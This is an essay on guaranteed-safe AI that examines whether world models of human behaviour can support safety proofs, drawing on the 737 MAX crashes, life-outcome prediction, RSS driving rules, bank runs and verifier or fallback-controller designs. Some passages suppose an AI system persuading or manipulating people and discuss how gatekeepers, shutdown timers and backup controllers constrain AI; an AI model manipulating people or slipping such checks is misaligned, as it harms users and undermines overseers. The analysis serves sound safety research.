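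This fault occurred on three flights. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the crew used two switches to disconnect the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. They reconnected it, saw the problem return, disconnected it again, and landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, a different crew countered more than 20 automatic nose-down commands in six minutes, the last few only partly, before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently did disconnect the motor, but the aircraft was still pulling nose-down. The flight data suggest that they later reconnected it, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died.

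The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The NTSB's chairman stressed in its announcement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

Boeing had concluded that pilots could return the aircraft to level flight using the normal controls. Someone could have written a flawless proof from Boeing's assumptions and the added premise that pilots would do so immediately. The crossover model would not have exposed the mistake, because it describes how pilots reduce one visible error, while these crews had to work out which of several warnings mattered most.

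Testing pilots with all the alerts active would have been a better check. The NTSB asked the regulator to require manufacturers to consider the alerts together, and also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint study by the regulator and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The manufacturers' association GAMA (2023) reviewed the recommendations after the crashes, and the review's twelve topics still included flight-crew assumptions, pilots' response times and how to choose representative pilots for tests.

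### Predicting the course of a life

Whereas pilots have a defined task and a written procedure, the Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions of more open-ended behaviour. It used a long-running study of thousands of families with children born around 2000 in large US cities. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including whether a family would be evicted or a parent would lose a job. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

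One task was to predict a child's school grades at age 15 from data collected between birth and age 9. The teams had 12,942 variables, such as family income and teachers' reports, and could train their algorithms on 2,121 children whose later grades they knew. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best algorithm had an R² of 0.19. Since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9, its typical error was 90% of the error from predicting the average grade for every child. The organisers reported in 2020 that a simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

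The percentage of correct predictions would have looked more impressive. About 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, so someone who predicted "no eviction" for every family would have been right about 94% of the time without identifying any family at risk.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

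Irreducible error comes from differences between people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the algorithm's prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose half of the children with a certain record get an average grade of 2 and the other half get 4. The best prediction is 3, which is wrong by 1 for every child, so the irreducible error is 1² = 1. An algorithm that predicts 2.8 adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04, which is all that a better algorithm can remove.

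To find the sources of the errors, the team interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. One girl, whom the researchers call Bella, struggled at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. This happened after the last data the algorithms could use. A boy called Charles was predicted to average 3.15 but reported 1.75 because he spent that term taking online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs. Another girl, Lola, did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school when her mother could not. The survey had not recorded such help.

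Any child's grades are easy to explain in hindsight, so the researchers did not tell the main interviewer in each case what the child's predicted and actual grades were. Their interviews revealed plausible causes of the prediction errors, but 40 families are too few to show how much of the total error each cause explains.

Collecting more variables can reduce the irreducible error, but the algorithm then has more to learn from the same number of children. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

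Different kinds of data may help more. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their abilities and education. The accuracy was close to or better than that of predictions based on genetic data or expert assessment. The study cautions that the results may not apply to today's pupils. The writers also had no reason to impress an algorithm, but applicants would if a university used such predictions to select students. No essay would contain information about unforeseen events such as the death of Bella's father.

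### Language models as simulated people

Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by and about people, so they may capture regularities that a survey of a few thousand families cannot reveal. Developers might want to use them because, as Worden (2026) explains in *AI and World Models*, a world model can stop an AI system from causing harm only if it forecasts how people will react as well as what will happen physically. However, Worden also argues that nobody can build a manageable theory of how a large neural network works, so he wants developers to build these world models from conventional software or symbolic AI.

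The most ambitious simulator of individual choices is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did in nearly every experiment. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the option a person chose, compared with 57% for the psychological models.

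Centaur also did well on some altered experiments. One used a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and another offered three options instead of two. This suggests that Centaur had learned more than the wording of particular tasks.

Critics doubt that Centaur reaches its answers the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that did not depend on the task. The criticism matters for safety because an AI system that changes people's circumstances also changes the task they face.

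Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested predictions of average effects instead of individual choices. They collected 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 US participants, in which researchers had shown different groups different texts and compared their answers. They gave the materials to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which predicted how each group would respond. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments still unpublished when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the model had not simply memorised the results.

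Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three texts change support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly but are double the true effects. GPT-4 tended to exaggerate effects. It was also considerably less accurate in a separate set of very large studies, especially those that measured behaviour outside surveys.

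Other researchers try to build a "digital twin", a simulation of one person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model's answers matched the person's 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time, so the twins were about 85% as accurate as the people were. Simulations based only on facts such as age and sex were about 71% as accurate.

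A larger test by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) was less encouraging. In 19 studies with 164 outcomes, digital twins were 75% accurate, but the correlation between their answers and the real people's was only about 0.2. Simulations based on demographic facts alone were just as accurate, although their correlation was lower.

These figures are compatible because a simulated answer can be close to a person's real answer without depending on anything about that person. Suppose people's answers are split evenly among the five points of a 1-to-5 scale, and a simulation always answers 3. Its average error is 1.2 points out of a possible 4, which counts as 70% accuracy, even though it cannot distinguish one person from another.

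A language model can also write an explicit model of a social situation for a verifier to examine. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to do this for nine simple games with known rules, listing the players, their possible actions and the consequences. Of 135 attempts, 134 produced a model that ran without formal errors, but only 28 of these exactly matched the correct structure. The average agreement was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most common fault was structure that did not belong in the game.

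Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because two models can divide the same situation into steps differently. The team also switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered the scores. But if a model contains an invented rule, a proof about that model may not apply to the real game. Nobody has a complete list of rules for a conversation between a doctor and a patient that a model could be compared with.

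### Averages, individuals and new interventions

Whether an average is enough depends on the specification. Suppose an AI medical adviser has 100,000 users, each with a 2% chance of misreading a warning. If their errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that between about 1,910 and 2,090 of them will misread it. A clinic can use this range to plan staffing for follow-up calls. But if the specification requires that nobody misread the warning, the system will almost certainly violate it, and the average does not show which users need help.

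Even the range holds only if users make mistakes independently. If a popular video explains the warning incorrectly, many users may make the same mistake at once, and the total could be several times higher. Adding more users does not reduce this kind of error.

Language models have improved since these studies, and newer ones will probably simulate people better, which would reduce learning error. With longer interviews or medical records, developers could also distinguish people who look identical in today's data. Neither improvement shows how people will react to something unlike anything in the data. In most of Hewitt's experiments, participants read a short text, then answered questions about it. An AI companion that talks to the same people every day for a year could affect them in ways those experiments did not measure.

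Developers can measure the companion's average effect without a simulator by giving it to a few thousand randomly chosen people and comparing them with others who do not use it. The effect may change when everyone has the companion, because people then also react to each other's use of it. A three-month trial also cannot detect effects that take a year to appear.

### When people are predictable

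The crossover model works under unusually favourable conditions. The pilot has one narrow task and sees the result of each movement within a fraction of a second. Training has removed most bad methods, and the pilot gains nothing by misleading the people who model him. A teenager deciding how hard to work at school, by contrast, has many goals, and some consequences appear only years later. A bank that sells risky securities gains directly if it finds a weakness in a rating agency's model.

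These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each condition matters. The evidence is strongest for the narrow task, because McRuer and Krendel could compare the same pilot's behaviour across different simulated aircraft. The pilot's behaviour varied less when there were fewer ways to stay in control. Training and the desire to regain control were not enough for the 737 MAX crews, who faced several possible explanations for what was happening at once.

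Designers can create some of the conditions that make human responses predictable. A hospital could let an AI system recommend insulin doses only to trained nurses, who choose from a short list of responses and see a new glucose reading every few minutes. The hospital could then measure how often the nurses notice a dangerous recommendation, including on a busy night with other alarms sounding. If the same system advised the public directly, the hospital could not rely on those measurements. Some users would misunderstand or ignore the advice, and a few might enter false readings to get the dose they wanted.

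## Bounding behaviour instead of predicting it

Nobody can predict how each user of a public insulin adviser will respond to it, but a safety proof may not need such a prediction. The proof can instead use a model that lists everything a user might do, and show that the system is safe in every case.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose this method for the parts of a world model that describe people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret. Instead, they suggest a nondeterministic model that contains a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning probabilities to those behaviours. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

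For the thermostat, such a model would assume that someone might open or close the window at any moment. The proof that the room stays above 16 °C would then fail, because the room cools to 10 °C while the window is open. But the engineer would find this out before installing the thermostat.

Giving the open window a probability of 50% would be less cautious, because it implies that the window is open about half the time, which may be false. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues that models need nondeterminism because some sets of possibilities come with no probabilities and no natural way to treat them as equally likely.

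### A safe following distance

Self-driving cars provide the best-developed example. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. Their first rule is not to hit another car from behind. A car must therefore stay far enough back to stop in time if the car in front suddenly brakes. The smallest safe distance is

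d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and afterwards brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². In the worst case:

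- The rear car speeds up for one second, covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s.
- It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop.
- The front car brakes at 8 m/s² from the start and stops after 20²/16 = 25 m.

The front car is slower from the moment it brakes, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond this way until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, provided the front car never brakes harder than B or drives backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal version of the proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The model leaves the control choices nondeterministic, so the proof covers every choice the rules allow.

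The formula itself is ordinary mechanics, but its inputs have different origins:

| Input | Value | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | 20 m/s | Measurement |
| Response time ρ | 1 s | The rear car's sensors and software |
| Acceleration a | 2 m/s² | The rear car's software |
| Own braking b | 4 m/s² | The rear car's brakes, tyres and road |
| Front car's braking B | 8 m/s² | The other car's brakes and tyres, and its driver |

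If the rear car drives itself, only B depends on another person. The rear car needs no theory of why or how often drivers brake, but it does need a correct limit on how hard they brake. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 22.2 m, and a rear car that started 56.5 m behind hits it at about 4.7 m/s.

Physics limits how wrong the assumption about B can be. With a friction coefficient of 1.3, the top of the recommended range for dry roads, tyres can decelerate a car at about 12.8 m/s², which would require a gap of about 66 m. A gap of 81.5 m is enough even if the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, so that distance is safe however the driver in front brakes.

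### Deciding what to expect of other drivers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their rules on the duty of care, a legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. Drivers can expect some mistakes from each other, but they could not drive at all if they had to prepare for everything, so the team does not recommend using the widest possible set. They want regulators to choose limits such as B.

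This also changes what the proof guarantees. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee that the self-driving car never causes an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it is never in one. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

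IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers such assumptions. In an overview, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several driving situations, the standard lists the assumptions that developers must consider. When a car follows another vehicle, they need a maximum for how hard that vehicle brakes. When a pedestrian may cross the road, they need limits on the pedestrian's speed, on how quickly the pedestrian changes direction, and on response time.

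The overview uses symbols for these limits and gives no values. One of the few numbers in regulation at the time came from Germany, where developers could assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that limit in the example would increase the gap from 56.5 m to 61.5 m. A later guide, IEEE (2024), covers how developers can choose values for a particular situation, update them as the situation changes, and check their choice against the output of their safety model.

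According to the IEEE working group's web page (*WG*), the standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. For example, a car could use the right limit for a pedestrian's speed and still fail to detect the pedestrian.

### The cost of caution

A wider set of behaviours makes the proof apply to more situations, but it leaves the system fewer safe actions. If cars are 4.5 m long and travel at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,180 cars an hour with gaps of 56.5 m and about 840 with gaps of 81.5 m. Other drivers may also move into the larger gaps, which would force the self-driving car to fall back again.

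For pedestrians the cost can be much higher. IEEE's overview includes speeds from a review of 30 technical documents: an average of 1.5 m/s at one type of crossing, a maximum of 4.6 m/s in one study of people crossing illegally, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running. Suppose a car must always be able to stop before a pedestrian standing 6 m from its lane could get there. If the car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², the assumed speed of the pedestrian determines how fast it may drive:

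| Pedestrian's assumed top speed | Time to reach the lane | Car's maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 4.0 s | 76 km/h |
| 4.6 m/s | 1.3 s | 17 km/h |
| 12.4 m/s | 0.48 s | 0 km/h |

In the last row, the pedestrian could reach the lane before the car began to brake, so the car is not allowed to move. On a city street, someone is nearly always within 6 m of the lane.

Designers can recover some usefulness without assuming anything more about people. If the rear car in the first example responds in 0.5 s instead of 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe gap falls from 56.5 m to 22 m, with the same assumption about the driver in front. A car with faster brakes could also pass pedestrians at a higher speed.

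In an online comment, Dalrymple wrote that the most likely failure of his approach is an AI system that does nothing, which he considers the better way to fail. In a discussion of his 2023 post *A list of core AI safety problems*, he explained that nobody releases a system if its bound is sound but too loose to justify confidence in it. However, a company that has spent years on a car that cannot leave the garage has a strong incentive to assume that pedestrians move more slowly. The proof will then succeed, but the assumed limit on pedestrian speed may be false.

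### A bank run and a persuasive message

Physics provides a worst case that the following car can prepare for. In a bank run, many customers withdraw their money at once because they fear that the bank will fail. Suppose an AI system manages a bank's cash and its messages to customers, and the specification is that the bank can always pay every withdrawal. The bank has €1 billion in deposits and €200 million in cash, and it needs three days to sell its other assets. If customers withdraw at most 5% of the deposits per day, the cash lasts four days and the bank is safe. If they withdraw 25% on the first day, the bank cannot pay them all.

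Past bank runs are a poor basis for a limit on future withdrawals. In September 2008, customers of the US bank Washington Mutual withdrew about 9% of its deposits in ten days. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew about a quarter of its deposits in one day, and by the next morning they had asked to withdraw most of the rest. They could move money online and warn each other within minutes.

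Withdrawals do have a limit, since customers cannot withdraw more than they have deposited. But to be safe even if customers withdrew everything, the bank would have to keep all its deposits in cash and lend none of them. Like the car that may not move, it would be safe but of little use.

The verifier also can't use a set this wide to decide which message to send. Customers might withdraw anything from 0% to 100% of deposits after either a reassuring announcement or a false rumour. To show that the announcement is safer, someone would have to rule out some reactions to it, using evidence about how customers respond. The method then depends on the kind of prediction it was meant to replace.

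A bank can limit total withdrawals by capping what each customer can take out. If it has 50,000 customers and its software allows each of them to withdraw €1,000 a day, total daily withdrawals cannot exceed €50 million, or 5% of deposits. But this changes the specification, because the bank now pays only the withdrawals it permits. Customers who need more money for a house or a wage bill have to wait, and news of the limit could start a run on other banks.

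Physical limits are even less help with persuasion. A message of a few words can lead someone to stop taking a medicine or transfer their savings to a fraudster. Suppose the specification requires that nobody come to harm after reading a message. If the model includes every reaction a person is physically capable of, even "good morning" violates the specification. Excluding harmful reactions to the system's messages would make the proof circular, because it would assume that the messages are safe.

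A commenter on Dalrymple's post raised the related objection that an AI system might persuade people of something false or against their values, and that it is hard to see how anyone could check for this without first defining those values formally. Dalrymple replied that his proposed system would not use persuasive arguments to get its plans approved. It would submit each plan with a proof that it meets the specification, and people would settle questions of value earlier, when writing the specification.

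He also gave a safety reason for leaving human behaviour largely open in the model. A planner that lacks a detailed model of how people respond to language cannot use one to find words that manipulate them. He conceded that someone could misuse the system by adding such a model. The argument is plausible for a system that designs power stations, for example, because it has little need to influence anyone. But the argument does not establish a limit on the effect of messages from a system whose job is to talk to people.

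Dalrymple's other comments largely accept this restriction. One valuable task he suggests people could specify is installing solar panels with robots that speak to people only from a highly structured script. He thinks AI systems at or above human level should influence people's minds only by achieving agreed goals in the world, at least until researchers solve the harder problem of aligning such systems with human values. That would rule out very capable general-purpose chatbots.

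### Where would the error probability come from?

A set of permitted behaviours can leave out something that people do. The guarantee is then only as strong as the lower limit (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε bounds the chance of an error in each of n steps. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the limit is about 0.37. Raising it to 0.99 over the same 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 0.00001.

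The proof and this ε guarantee only that the probability of harm is at most 37%. The actual probability may be lower, because the model can be wrong without causing harm. If the front driver brakes harder than the model allows but the gap happens to be 100 m, no harm results.

The formula also requires ε to be an upper limit at every step, given that the model has been right so far. The average error rate is not enough, as three models with an error probability of 0.001 at any given step show:

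- If errors are independent, the chance of 1,000 correct steps is 37%.
- If exactly one error occurs at a random point in every 1,000 steps, the chance is zero.
- If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong throughout and is otherwise always right, the chance is 99.9%.

Errors about people are often shared, as in the third model. If a bank's model underestimates how quickly customers can organise a run, it is wrong about every customer on every day. The risk then depends on the probability that the basic assumption is false, and thousands of ordinary days provide little evidence about that.

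In some engineered settings, researchers can estimate how wrong a model is. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work on learned world models with a measurable abstraction error, the error from replacing the detailed environment with a simpler model. Researchers can also collect data on traffic, such as how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s².

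However, showing that a probability is very small takes an enormous amount of data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want fewer than one death per billion hours of driving. They calculate that developers would need to drive about 30 billion miles to show by testing alone that they had met this target, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

A simulator does not solve the problem. Suppose it has estimated the accident rate of one driving program to within one in a billion. A new version has a one in 100 million chance of making a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include this confusion, because the old program never caused it. If so, its estimate for the new program is too low, even though its estimate for the old one is still correct. Lucas made the same objection to economic models fitted under an earlier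 policy.

People may also change their behaviour after the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers could become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which could invalidate an earlier safety record. An ε measured in the first year would then be too low by the fifth.

There is even less to measure for bank runs. Serious runs are rare, and each happens under different rules and with different technology, so a figure such as 0.001 would mainly express someone's judgement. Ammann suggests in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 version of ARIA's plan, that verification in fields such as macroeconomics may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check can reveal that two assumptions contradict each other, but it can't estimate ε, because a consistent model can still be false.

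### Imprecise probabilities, short horizons and fallbacks

A model can specify a range of probabilities, or more generally a set of probability distributions, which is less precise than an exact probability but more informative than a bare list of possibilities. This approach is called imprecise probability, and it requires the verifier to prove its bound for the worst distribution in the set.

Suppose that, in the hospital where nurses check an AI system's insulin recommendations, at most 100 in a million recommendations are dangerous, and trials suggest that nurses catch between 90% and 99% of these. A single estimate of 95% gives 5 harmful doses per million recommendations. The range gives a guaranteed limit of 10 per million, because in the worst case nurses miss 10% of the dangerous recommendations. A model that lists only "notices" and "does not notice" as possible outcomes, with no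 rates, has to allow for nurses missing every dangerous recommendation, so its limit is 100 per million.

The range is therefore more cautious than a single estimate and more useful than a list. Ammann includes imprecise probabilistic models among the systems that ARIA's programme aims to be able to verify. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains Dalrymple's earlier proposals, recommends infra-Bayesianism, a related theory, for uncertainty that is hard to quantify.

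But the range must contain the true value. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a system's predictions even when they are wrong. After months of seeing correct recommendations, nurses may check less carefully and catch only 60% of the dangerous ones. The limit would then be 40 per million, four times what the hospital guaranteed. To keep the guarantee valid, the hospital could regularly insert fake dangerous recommendations, stop them before they reach a patient, and measure how many the nurses catch.

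Another remedy is to limit how long the system acts before people review it. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability is 99% for ten steps but 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple proposes a shutdown timer, so that people can change course at regular intervals. This helps only if they find and correct mistakes during the reviews, because a hundred periods of ten steps still add up to 1,000 steps. Some effects are also hard to catch with any schedule of reviews, since a bank run can be over within a day, while a false belief may do no harm until years after the conversation that caused it.

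With a fallback controller, nobody has to prove in advance that a complicated AI system always acts safely. In Dalrymple's version, the AI system proposes an action, and a verifier checks that a simple backup controller could very probably still bring the plant to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, because the verifier established at the previous step that it could recover from the present state. In a self-driving car with enough space ahead, the backup can brake to a stop.

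Finding a backup for the bank is harder. Suspending withdrawals protects its cash but may frighten customers of other banks. Users also remember what a chatbot told them after it is switched off. Designers can sometimes create a backup by delaying the consequences. If a bank holds every large transfer for 24 hours, a customer has time to cancel after an AI system persuades them to send away their savings. A verifier can prove that the money stays in the account that long, but not that the customer will cancel.

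## Must guaranteed-safe AI stay in physics-dominated domains?

Many of the proofs so far cover a machine but not the people who use it or respond to it. They suggest a general argument:

1. A safety guarantee is only as good as its world model.
2. People can trust a world model enough for a guarantee only if it rests on policy-invariant laws or on limits that someone enforces.
3. Social systems offer neither.
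4. Guarantees therefore stop where physics stops.

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI define a guarantee relative to a world model, so they accept that the guarantee is only as good as the model. Some critics doubt that anyone can guarantee much even about physical systems.

### Proofs about models and claims about the world

Andrew Dickson made this criticism in a 2024 essay, arguing that a proof about a deployed AI system can only concern a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. One of his examples is the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a formal guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson concluded that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, drones that provably never hurt anyone, or chatbots that provably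 never misinform.

Supporters replied that Dickson was attacking broader claims than they had made. He had written that they mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe pointed out that the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues lets the safety specification include probabilities of harm. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), added that a proof can establish a limit such as "at most a 1% chance that the temperature exceeds 15 °C". Dickson had also objected that a prover would need detailed data about the starting state of the world. Ammann answered that this is true only of models that make exact predictions. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 °C can be correct even if nobody knows the temperature.

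In a discussion of *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), an early draft of his proposals, Dalrymple wrote that he used to share the critics' objection that no formal model can prove anything about the real world. He had come to think that people could make good enough models, but probably only by using sets of probability distributions for what nobody can quantify.

The dispute about DNA machines is partly a dispute about what the machine has to do. Supporters have proposed at least three specifications, which need very different models:

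- The machine makes only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's reply, explained that he and the physicist Max Tegmark had meant this in their 2023 proposal for provably safe systems. The machine only has to compare sequences, and the biology is left to the board.
- The machine refuses any virus that could enter a human cell. Ammann suggests checking each protein of the virus against each protein on the cell's surface. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, that is 90,000 pairs, each in a tiny patch of membrane.
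- The machine refuses any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another substance harmful to health. This is the version in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, and it needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

Dickson argued that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. This is a strong criticism of the specification that covers every harmful sequence, but it does not apply to the approved list. Ammann's check on cell entry falls between the two. It avoids simulating a body, but would reject some useful gene therapies and accept a virus that destroys wheat.

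Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, makes a more general complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model leaves the problem unsolved, because people who doubted that an AI system was safe must now decide whether the model matches the world. He would rather they list the dangers and examine each one directly.

Replacing one question with another can still help if the new question is easier to answer. For the tank, "will it overflow?" became a question about a floor area, a flow rate and a valve, which anyone can check with simple instruments. For a chatbot, "will this message harm anyone?" becomes a question about how every possible reader would react, which is no easier to answer than the original.

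### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex for an adequate model, and they offer three replies.

A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model produces a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This makes guarantees more accurate but not more useful. Suppose a model predicts that a sales chatbot will talk between 0% and 30% of its customers into purchases they cannot afford. A verifier can prove an upper limit of 30%, but no regulator would approve a chatbot on that basis.

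In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that models can be both sound and informative. He also thought that monitoring a system during operation would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He seems to be mistaken about monitoring, because the guarantee holds only while the model fits the world, and a monitor checks whether it still does.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models can exist if AI can become as powerful as the most worrying scenarios assume. In those scenarios, an AI system carries out complicated plans with high reliability, which it could not do if the consequences of its actions were unpredictable.

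Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that supports part of this argument. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then calculate an estimate of P, with an error of at most

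√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with an unknown probability. It can aim for the door to open at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or more than 30 times. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely. If its choice changes when the threshold is raised from 30 to past 40, the door opens about 40% of the time. We can therefore infer the probability from the robot's choices, even if its designers never gave it a model.

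The result is weakest for rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety. For an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with a probability of 0.5. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit is 0.0047, so even an estimate of zero would fall within it. To limit the error to a tenth of that probability, the agent would have to handle goals with about 222,000 steps. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn every unlikely transition. They also prove that an agent whose goals lie only one step ahead need not learn a world model.

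The method can work better than the theorem guarantees. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no meaningful limit on the error. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

Social systems, however, violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires fixed probabilities, but people change how they respond when a policy changes. It also requires the agent to see the complete state of its environment, which includes intentions the agent cannot see. Finally, every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible harm such as a death. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent able to cause such harm contains an accurate model of the people it affects.

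Even when an agent has a model, the model may be too crude to support a proof. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in simulation. The engineers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This was good enough to beat most people in a game where a modelling error only loses a point, but nobody had proved a limit on the error.

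An attacker can be even less accurate, because a harmful plan can work with a model that is right often enough. A fraudster who sends a million messages and succeeds with one in a thousand has 1,000 victims, and does not need to know in advance who they will be. A guarantee needs a model that is never wrong in a way that matters, so guaranteeing that nobody loses money would require one that covers all million recipients.

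Their remaining reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a specification holds, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims an equally strong guarantee without a model. But some methods give weaker guarantees based on weaker assumptions. For example, a randomised trial of an AI companion needs no theory of how people respond to it, as long as later users resemble the participants. To prove that the companion never harms anyone, its developers would have to model every conversation with every user.

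### Software, where people write the rules

Software is a counterexample to the restriction argument because people stipulate its rules. The definition of a programming language specifies what each instruction does, so nobody has to estimate it from data, and predicting a program's result doesn't change it. A model of a program can therefore be trustworthy even though it contains no physics.

Such a model can still be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds warns against proofs about neural networks that treat a computer's numbers as if they were real numbers. In a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Someone who reasons with real numbers could prove that a counter that repeatedly adds 1 in this format always increases, but the actual counter would stop at 16,777,216. Modelers can fix this error by looking up the rule in the format's specification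 and adding it to the model, but no specification exists for how shoppers or voters behave.

In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers built systems from formally verified software components, including seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Ammann's 2026 plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, these components withstood sustained attacks by specialist testers, even in a helicopter with people on board. The main obstacle to wider use has been the labour of writing proofs, which AI can increasingly do.

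Large neural networks are themselves software, but Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model far too big to verify, and Ammann largely agrees. She and Omohundro instead want to verify what the network proposes. In Omohundro's version, an AI system must submit each solution with a proof that it meets the specification. A simple program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and blocks the solution if the check fails. The proof may be extremely hard to find, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it.

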